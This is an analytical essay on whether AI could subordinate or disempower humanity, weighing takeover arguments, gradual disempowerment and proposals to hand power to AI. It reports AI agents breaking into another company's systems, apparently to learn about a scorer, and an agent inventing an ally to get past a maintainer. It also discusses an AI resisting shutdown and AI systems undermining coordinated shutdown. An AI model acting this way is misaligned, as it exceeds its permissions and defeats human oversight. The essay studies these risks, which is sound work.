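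Boudry's positive argument builds on his comparison of AI developers to dog breeders. In biology, he says, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI companies decide which models to train, copy and release, so by this test their models are thoroughly domesticated. The companies also have commercial reasons to select for friendliness, since customers complain about a chatbot that insults or endangers them. AI could even become tamer than livestock, because it has no wild instincts to breed out. Boudry says an AI system should have no self-preservation instinct, and his ideal is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants diners to eat it.

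In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks replies that the people who breed AI systems are under selection too. He argues that competing companies and armies that hand more work to capable, autonomous AI will displace those that hold back. A careful company may prefer a docile system that checks every decision with a person. But if a rival wins customers with a system that works unsupervised, the careful company has to copy it or shrink. Over time, competition determines which systems are used, regardless of what any single developer would have chosen.

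Boudry accepts that the market selects among AI systems, but he expects it to select for helpfulness. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what buyers can see. Customers notice immediately when a chatbot is rude, but they can't tell an agent that cheats only when nobody can detect it from an honest one, and the cheating agent may get better results. Dog breeders had an easier job because they could see which dogs bit.

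In a talk with the same title as the essay, Boudry concedes that AI could become very dangerous if people let it "go feral" and evolve blindly. *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (Cashmore, 2026) describes one way this might begin. If a system rewrote its own code to compete for resources, it could develop tendencies to preserve itself without having any feelings, as many living things survive without consciously wanting to.

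The argument from instrumental goals does not depend on a drive to dominate, and neither reply addresses this. Omohundro's chess robot has no evolutionary past. It resists being unplugged because it could not win games afterwards, and it would still have that reason if a designer removed every trace of a survival instinct. To make the robot like Boudry's cow, a designer would have to make it accept being switched off even when that meant winning fewer games. This is an alignment problem, which a tame ancestry does not solve.

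The agents in the July attack were domesticated by Boudry's definition, since OpenAI controlled which models existed and who could use them. They still broke into another company's computers, so control over reproduction does not guarantee obedience. But if METR is right about their motive, they were looking for information about a scorer, and Boudry can fairly point out that they showed no interest in ruling anyone.

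### Whether people could stop them

A system with a reason to take control is dangerous only if it can succeed. In *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about power-seeking AI, argues that misaligned AI would work against the people trying to correct it, and might be more intelligent than they are. He contrasts this with a plane crash, which does not spread, and nuclear contamination, which spreads but does not resist cleanup.

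Christiano's second lecture was about what AI systems could do in such a contest. He said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. A company can copy a trained program onto as many computers as it can afford, whereas a person takes about two decades to grow up. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects such systems to be able to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, design new weapons, and take over robots and other infrastructure.

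Christiano thinks shutting the systems down would be harder than it sounds. A country that switched off its AI would be at a disadvantage against countries that didn't, so many people would have to agree to act together, and the AI systems could interfere with that agreement. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's example of a government that takes drastic steps to reassert control. An ordinary person might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the crisis, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. AI systems could encourage the confusion, recruit human allies, and set people with conflicting aims against one another.

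A takeover of this kind could work through people, much as a coup depends on soldiers and officials who believe their orders are legitimate. In a very small example from the British test, the agent tried to get past the maintainer by inventing someone who agreed with it.

AI systems that seized power before robots could maintain them would still be vulnerable to a strike by human engineers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives another reason for doubt. In the usual story, one superintelligence, working alone under hostile conditions, invents a weapon that kills everyone. A system that could do this would have to be far more intelligent than Einstein or von Neumann, and many weaker generations would come before it. These might be as capable as great scientists and still cooperative enough to help people solve alignment or prepare defences.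 They can help only if they are honest and people have time to use them. Christiano's scenario also requires less of any single system, because many systems act together and rely partly on human allies.

According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. This view does not rule out a takeover that most people would survive.

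### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report made public in April 2021, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each by 2070. The premises concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or political strategy.

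Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
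| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% in the fifth row is the figure most relevant to subordination, because the sixth premise only adds a judgement about how bad the result would be. Carlsmith called his estimates highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

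The calculation is most useful for seeing which disagreements matter. If someone were certain that companies would build and deploy such systems, and kept Carlsmith's other numbers, the fifth row would rise to 10.4%. Boudry's readers might put the third premise at 10% instead of 40% because they think developers can breed obedient systems fairly easily. Again keeping Carlsmith's other numbers, that would lower the fifth row to 1.4%. If Christiano's second lecture persuaded someone that people could not organise a shutdown in time, and they doubled the fifth premise to 80%, the row would rise to 10.8%.

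Splitting an argument into many premises can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is. People hesitate to give any single premise a probability close to 100%, and multiplying six premises at 90% each gives only 53%. The argument may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises require AI systems to seek power, so his figure excludes every future in which people lose power to systems that never sought it.

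## How people could lose power without a takeover

People could lose power to AI even if every system did what its owner asked. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers systemic, meaning that they come from the way AI fits into an economy or a political system. Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known version, gradual disempowerment, in January 2025.

### Why institutions serve people

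Kulveit and colleagues argue that there are two reasons governments, companies and cultures mostly give people what they want. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and boycotting, and the institutions can't run without people. A factory owner who cares nothing about the staff still needs them healthy enough to turn up for work, and a dictator still needs police who will obey. The researchers suspect that this dependence does more for citizens than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

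AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove the dependence on people. It would also weaken people's deliberate steering, because a strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Nobody has to intend this, because organisations that kept people on would fall behind in the kind of competition Hendrycks describes.

### The economy

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people spend what they earn from work, which gives companies a reason to serve them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have more reason to serve whoever had the money. That could be the owners of AI companies, or AI systems that run businesses and buy chips, electricity and land for those businesses.

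Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer capable people and make replacing workers with AI more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, workers could be at risk even while their wages are rising.

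People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and people direct 90 of them. Output then grows to 1,000 units, of which people direct 200. They have more than twice as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. If their incomes doubled but AI companies bid up the prices of land, energy and food fivefold, people could buy only 40% as much of these as before, even while the economy boomed by the usual measures.

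### Culture

The argument about culture treats ideas and customs a little like living things, in that the ones that are good at spreading become common. Until now they have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Even a harmless custom can run short of followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that practised celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

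AI systems that write, recommend and reply could keep an idea in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text later models learned from. A few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models behave like Sydney.

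Sydney did little harm, and this is the most speculative part of the argument. An idea that only programs exchange hurts nobody until it changes what people or machines do. A more ordinary worry is that AI could find irresistible stories and arguments much faster than people learn to resist them, as spammers and social media companies have already done with cruder tools.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

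Rulers have often given people schools, legal rights and votes partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers. A hypothetical country illustrates what could change if rulers no longer needed people for these roles.

Suppose that its government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from company profits. If half the workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose at least $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue. Automated companies then take over most of the work, and revenue rises to $400 billion, of which people contribute only $20 billion. The same strike now costs:

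$10 billion ÷ $400 billion = 2.5% of revenue

The government's reasons to invest in people change too. Say that a year of school costs it $10,000 per pupil and brings in $15,000 of extra tax by raising the pupil's later wages. A government that cared only about its budget would pay for the school. If machines do most jobs and the extra tax falls to $1,000, the same government would close it. The government could easily afford to keep the school open, since its revenue has quadrupled, but the pupils would now depend on its goodwill or on their parents' ability to vote it out.

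Soldiers have also limited what governments can do. In early 1917, the troops in Petrograd stopped firing on protesters and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with autonomous weapons and good enough surveillance would not have to worry about mutiny, and might stop a protest before it began. Officials limit governments less openly, as when a tax inspector overlooks a trivial offence or a clerk leaks an illegal order. Software that processes the same files might not do either of these things.

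Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out, a situation closer to relative disempowerment.

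The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. A government with strong institutions can apparently receive a lot of money its citizens did not earn and still answer to them. But even oil states rely on human soldiers and officials, so their history doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need people at all.

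Both degrees of disempowerment can occur in each area of life:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or public payments, but most investment serves AI operations | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
| Culture | People make more art than ever, but AI produces and selects most of what anyone sees | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it turns them against their own interests |
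| State | Services are excellent and elections continue, but votes change little | Officials and software treat people as a nuisance, under laws that people cannot understand |

Relative disempowerment would amount to subordination only if people could no longer reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that relying on AI does not necessarily lead to subordination.

### How one loss speeds the others

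Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in the economy, government or culture can be used to gain influence in the others, whether or not this helps people. A healthy government therefore may not repair a damaged economy, and public opinion may not keep the government honest. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same, and each favourable law would increase the profits they could spend on winning more.

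Remedies can also shift the problem from one area to another. If people lost their jobs and the government supported them from taxes on AI, they would have enough to live on. But they would lose their economic leverage over the government, which could then pressure them by threatening to stop the payments. *Position* urges countries to pass its proposed tax before their governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also make those governments more dependent on AI for their income.

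A government could instead restrict AI-made propaganda, but this would give it more power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would reduce that danger, but would leave policy more exposed to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe. Each of these remedies could still work. For example, a constitution could protect the payments from the government, provided that courts still had the power to enforce it.

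### Why owners and managers might let go

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI policy, described how the same process could happen within a company. OpenAI later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. Ball asked the audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run the factories. If they do this better than people, and better than people working with AI, human involvement only slows the company down. Its owners and managers then have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If the same thing happens across the world economy, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

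Losing power this way depends on human help no longer improving a computer's decisions, which has already happened in chess. In the mid-2000s, a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the human partner adds almost nothing. Companies' goals are vaguer than those in chess and their mistakes are more expensive, so a human check might remain worth the delay for much longer.

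Shareholders who let an AI system run their company can replace the system, just as they can replace a chief executive. Ball's argument holds only if taking back control would eventually become impractical, perhaps because nobody there still understood how the company worked, or because rivals would overtake it while it made the change. Governments could reduce the competitive pressure by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, as they do for prescriptions. A rule that applied to every company in a country would not put any of them at a disadvantage against domestic rivals, though it might against foreign ones.

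By "silent consensus" Ball means a belief, common in the AI industry but seldom stated, that people will stop being the main force in the world. He does not welcome that outcome. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share the belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Some in the industry do think it is good, which raises the separate question of handing over power on purpose.

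*Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that his remedies included incentives agreed between government and industry, and that he was willing to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few. The magazine objects that this would produce a monopoly. If so, most people might stay independent of AI only by depending more on a few companies and officials.

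### What conversations with AI assistants show

Researchers have begun to look for early signs of disempowerment in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

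They studied "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not more disempowered in this sense.

Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured whether a conversation *could* disempower the user. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers separately looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted following the advice.

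| Type | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's moral verdicts | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user lets the AI make decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The most common severe type appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Rates are much higher when moderate cases are included, and they depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three types, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately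 regretted it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me".

These figures are approximate. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often. The figures probably undercount actual harm, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell. The increase in potential came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot fully explain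 it. The researchers could not tell whether users had become more willing to confide in Claude or different people had started rating conversations.

Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. A company that trained its assistant simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

The study provides much less evidence about whether whole societies are losing power. Individuals can rely on poor advice from AI while voters, courts and legislators keep full control of the technology. Conversely, a translator who never uses a chatbot and understands exactly what is happening still loses bargaining power when clients switch to AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural than anything they measured, and that it could happen with or without individual disempowerment.

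Kulveit and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but the people in them mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could start to reflect human values less. Testing this would require evidence about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become.

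### Whether people could keep their influence

People could lose power even while keeping their votes and property, which seem like strong protections. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a more dramatic scenario, in which robots become legal persons in 2030 and people end up as a minority of voters. For that to happen, legislators would first have to give robots the vote, which human voters could refuse. Dependence on AI advice is harder to refuse because people may never get to vote on it.

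Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Modern investors can also keep pace with growth in a way that landlords could not, by buying shares in the whole stock market, including AI companies. This would protect people's incomes more than their influence, since small shareholders have little say in how companies behave. It would do nothing for the many people who own almost no shares, unless governments gave them some.

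Some doubt that people could lose power by accident if their AI systems were well aligned, because the systems would warn them. A warning would help people who had not noticed the problem. But Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system could follow its instructions while the overall result drifted away from what people wanted. For example, an honest AI adviser might tell a chief executive that replacing the staff will leave citizens powerless if every company does it. The chief executive may agree and still replace them, because holding back alone would ruin the company without preventing that outcome. The obstacle is a lack of coordination, which AI might also help with. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could negotiate on people's behalf, faster than people can.

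Earlier automation did not end popular rule, and Britain and the United States extended the vote to many more people as they industrialised. But this history cannot settle whether AI would cost people power. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Industrial countries also needed huge numbers of workers and soldiers, so the theory of Kulveit and colleagues would predict that their citizens gained power. The history does suggest that the danger remains limited as long as AI leaves people with plenty of work that others need.

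Another reply is that people have never controlled the world, and most have never understood it. In a *New York Times* column in October 2026, Ezra Klein worried about a future in which people no longer understand the systems that run their lives. His father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems had solved the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, answers that Klein is looking from the top of the intellectual hierarchy, and that most people already live among others who understand things better than they do. Ball concedes that nobody controls the world, but points out that humanity as a whole still has no serious rival for its resources. The experts whom ordinary people fail to understand still need other people for food, company and business, whereas AI systems might not.

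Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that people would fight back. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. Unions, voters, churches and rival governments would respond to what they saw coming, and their conflicts could slow the process, reverse it or lead to an unexpected outcome. He also stresses that beliefs can be self-fulfilling, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. By the same logic, Ball's silent consensus could be dangerous in itself, because people who think they are bound to lose control have little reason to defend it.

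Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance, because countries that gave up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind countries that did not. Whether they fell behind would depend on how large those benefits were. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while France kept most of its reactors running, and Germany remained a rich democracy. A country would give up much more by refusing AI if AI did most of the world's research and ran most of its armies. Resistance therefore has the best chance while people's work is still valuable enough for strikes to be effective.

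## Whether handing power to a benevolent AI would be servitude

People might also willingly give power to an AI they trusted to use it well. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that they would still be slaves. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, begins with a remark that *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Researchers who took such warnings seriously mostly tried to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded, people would still be the pets of a kind owner.

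### The slave with a kind owner

Imagine a slave whose owner never beats him and lets him choose his work and spend his evenings as he likes. On a common view of freedom, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. On this view, the slave would be about as free as his neighbours.

Pettit thinks this misses what is wrong with slavery. The owner could sell the slave tomorrow, so the slave can do as he likes only while the owner permits it. The slave has to watch the owner's mood and avoid giving offence, even if the owner never punishes him. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make.

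Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A tax inspector interferes in people's lives, but she is not their master, because the law limits what she can demand, taxpayers can appeal, and voters can replace the government that employs her.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence because they would have reason to keep pleasing it, much as dogs please their owners to get fed.

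### From a friendly AI to a halt in research

Sparrow's argument has roughly five steps:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice and defeat any attempt to limit its power.
2. Only its own goals would then stop it from acting against people's interests.
3. Anyone who can interfere with others, and is restrained only by their own goals, dominates them.
4. People who are dominated are not free.
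5. If AI research has a real chance of producing a superintelligence, people who value freedom have a strong reason to stop it.

Sparrow's argument starts from a premise he shares with the researchers he criticises, who worry about friendliness because they expect a superintelligence to be unstoppable. It therefore has little force against weaker systems that people could reliably switch off. Sparrow does not claim to know whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and he notes that many computer scientists find the discussion silly.

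Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow argues that people would still not be free, because they would depend on what the AI wanted. They would be free only if its design made it *unable* to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its goals permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of what people want.

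Slowing AI development by a decade might give alignment researchers time to make a superintelligence kinder, but by Pettit's definition people would be no freer under it. The extra time would protect their freedom only if they used it to find ways to check the AI's power, or to decide against building it.

### Whether a right of recall would help

Elected governments also have great power over people, but Pettit does not regard them all as masters. He asks whether citizens can effectively contest what a government does. They can sue it, criticise it in the newspapers and vote it out. Sparrow adds that they can overthrow it as a last resort. A constitution could try to limit an AI government in the same way, by listing its powers and letting voters dismiss it.

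Whether a right to dismiss the AI would prevent servitude depends on who carries out the dismissal. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply, but city engineers maintain the manual valves and practise using them. The city can dismiss the system even if it doesn't cooperate. Now suppose a national AI government commands the police, the army and the data centres it runs on. If voters dismiss it and it steps down, they get what they wanted only because it chose to obey, just as a slave might go free only because his owner agreed to his request.

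A right of recall therefore protects people's freedom only if they can enforce it themselves. They might keep separate control of the electricity supply, or rely on soldiers who take no orders from the AI. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, a superintelligent AI could get around any such arrangement. Less capable systems might not be able to, at least while people still knew how to do the work without them. People could lose that knowledge through competition, for the reasons Ball gives about companies.

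But Pettit's standard may be too strict. Democracies already depend on armies that could overthrow them. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that a large enough group of citizens could always combine to oppress the rest, so nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. If so, life under a friendly AI would differ from life in a democracy only in degree.

The difference in degree could still be large. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and thousands of soldiers who have never conspired are not a single agent. A general who plans a coup has to persuade officers who may refuse or report him. Copies of one AI model might agree much more easily, since an argument that persuades one will probably persuade many others. But they might not all agree. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join in.

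### Whether people could consent to it

A handover would be voluntary, which seems to distinguish it from slavery. But in *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed enforcing even a voluntary contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He thought society should generally let adults make their own choices when these mainly affect themselves, even foolish ones, because their liberty matters. Selling oneself into slavery would end that liberty for good, so Mill argued that freedom does not include being "free not to be free".

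Mill objects to giving up freedom permanently. His objection would not apply to an AI government that people could dismiss whenever they liked, any more than it applies to hiring a lawyer. Some philosophers reject the objection altogether. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. People make other irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney, although a donor remains free to make every later decision.

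Even if Nozick is right about individuals, a vote to hand over power would bind other people too. Suppose 60% of a country's 200 million voters approve a permanent handover. The AI then rules 80 million people who did not agree to it, and a century later it rules a population in which almost nobody voted on it. Ordinary constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can amend those, whereas they could change a permanent handover only if the AI let them.

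### Whether good government would be worth it

Someone could accept that a handover is servitude and still want it, because good government might matter more than self-government. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the case for handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He finds the idea plausible, but supports it only if it would be good for people. He distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace people even at the expense of their lives or interests, and calls that view very bad.

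Alexander thinks of the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish better than people, cities would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He compares the wish for human rulers to a nationalist's wish for rulers of the same ethnic group. To test his readers' intuitions, he imagines four human politicians and a perfectly aligned AI running for president of the United States in 2028. The AI cannot lie, has no selfish goals, takes advice, and agrees with the reader more than its rivals do. He argues that voters who reject it should count the lives that better government would have saved.

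Alexander also argues that handover could protect people from human tyrants. Once rulers no longer depended on workers and soldiers, a president with a robot army could stage a coup alone. If several leaders had to approve every order, they could stage one together. Alexander suggests making the robot soldiers loyal to democracy, so that they would refuse anyone's order to stage a coup. He concedes that this would be a kind of handover, and a more final one than relying on human soldiers. But he thinks that if people must depend on somebody's goodwill, an aligned AI could be safer than a politician.

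He calls this arrangement "Kemalist AI", apparently after the Turkish army, which regarded itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. That precedent is worrying, because the army overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980, both times claiming to protect the republic. Soldiers who guard democracy have to decide when it is in danger, and voters may have no way to overrule them.

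Another of Alexander's proposals would give each citizen an AI representative that would vote as the citizen would after thousands of hours of study and negotiation. The citizen could overrule it at any time. This is closer to ordinary delegation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander prefers his fifth and strongest proposal, which he calls "God". In it, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

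Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be handed power. An AI that behaved well only until it had power would pass the same tests as a benevolent one. It is also unclear what people would gain by making its power permanent. If the AI governed well, voters could keep it in office. If they gave it permanent power when they were 95% sure it was benevolent, they would be accepting a 5% chance of a mistake that nobody could correct.

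One reply, drawn from Alexander's argument about tyrants, is that a dictator could seize the power to dismiss the AI. The choice between temporary and permanent rule therefore depends partly on whether people have more to fear from the AI or from whoever controls its off switch. Spreading that control among many people would make it harder to seize, but would also make a bad AI harder to stop.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined an absolute ruler of superhuman ability who managed everything well. He argued that the ruler's subjects would have no reason to think about public affairs and would become passive. This is a problem for Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection, because people lose little by leaving their bins to somebody else. But many citizens of large democracies do little more than vote, so it is uncertain how much they would lose by handing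 power to an AI.

*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) links Alexander's "God" to much smaller examples of people leaving things to AI. A friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve a *Pokémon Blue* speedrun in which software plays the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game himself, and within a couple of days he held the world record.

Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become AI's pets, but says they should see this as a threat and not a promise. He does not say that freedom outweighs everything else. Even someone who agreed with Pettit about freedom could choose servitude if the alternative were extinction.

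### The dispute of November 2026

A developer at a large AI company described almost exactly that choice to Teslo, who does not name the company. He told her that permanent rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay on 11 November. She writes that many people there do consider a benevolent AI ruler one of the better outcomes. She has also heard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, though she does not think this view is common.

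Nobody has a reliable count of how many people in AI support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, with a higher share inside AI companies. Williams cites no survey for these figures, and Teslo's essay draws on conversations, so they are best treated as one observer's impression. Ball's description of the view as "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles is also an impression, and he included people who think a handover is inevitable but bad.

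The dispute became public on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. None of these employees spoke under their own names. A company spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

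Mills also described an Anthropic slide, disclosed during a lawsuit, that called the company's vision of a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans now. It dates from 2023, and its wording is ambiguous, since a god in a box would be both a ruler and a prisoner.

Amodei's own remarks are better evidence of his views. He told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, describes a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward and distribute resources to people accordingly. But he has said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions.

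He answered Mills the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit reprinted in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but thinks people should refuse to trade self-determination for efficiency or security even if it is true. He says the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. His position is much closer to Sparrow's than to Alexander's, because his objection would hold even if the AI governed well.

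Amodei accused his critics of confusing government with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that automation could save many lives, but that some jobs may need protection and people may prefer to do some things themselves. He also thinks there may have to be limits on AI building its own successors, because AI could then improve faster than people can control.

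The distinction answers some of the evidence against him, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP report, notes that he did not address his earlier remarks about handing safety-critical cases to AI or about AI systems ordering people around. He did respond to another quotation, in which he had said that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let anyone use its existing models for them, despite legal threats.

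The line between giving AI tasks and letting it govern may also be hard to maintain. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry increasingly struggles to keep the two apart. A country could end up governed by AI one task at a time, without anyone voting for it. A company could sincerely oppose a handover and still sell the systems that led to one.

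Executives at rival companies had rejected handing power to AI earlier in the month. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that offering to cure cancer if people gave up "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch. Common Dreams reports that Wang wants technology that gives everyone more agency. He believes this is possible, but says it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". He was writing after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help, though nobody had yet verified the proof.

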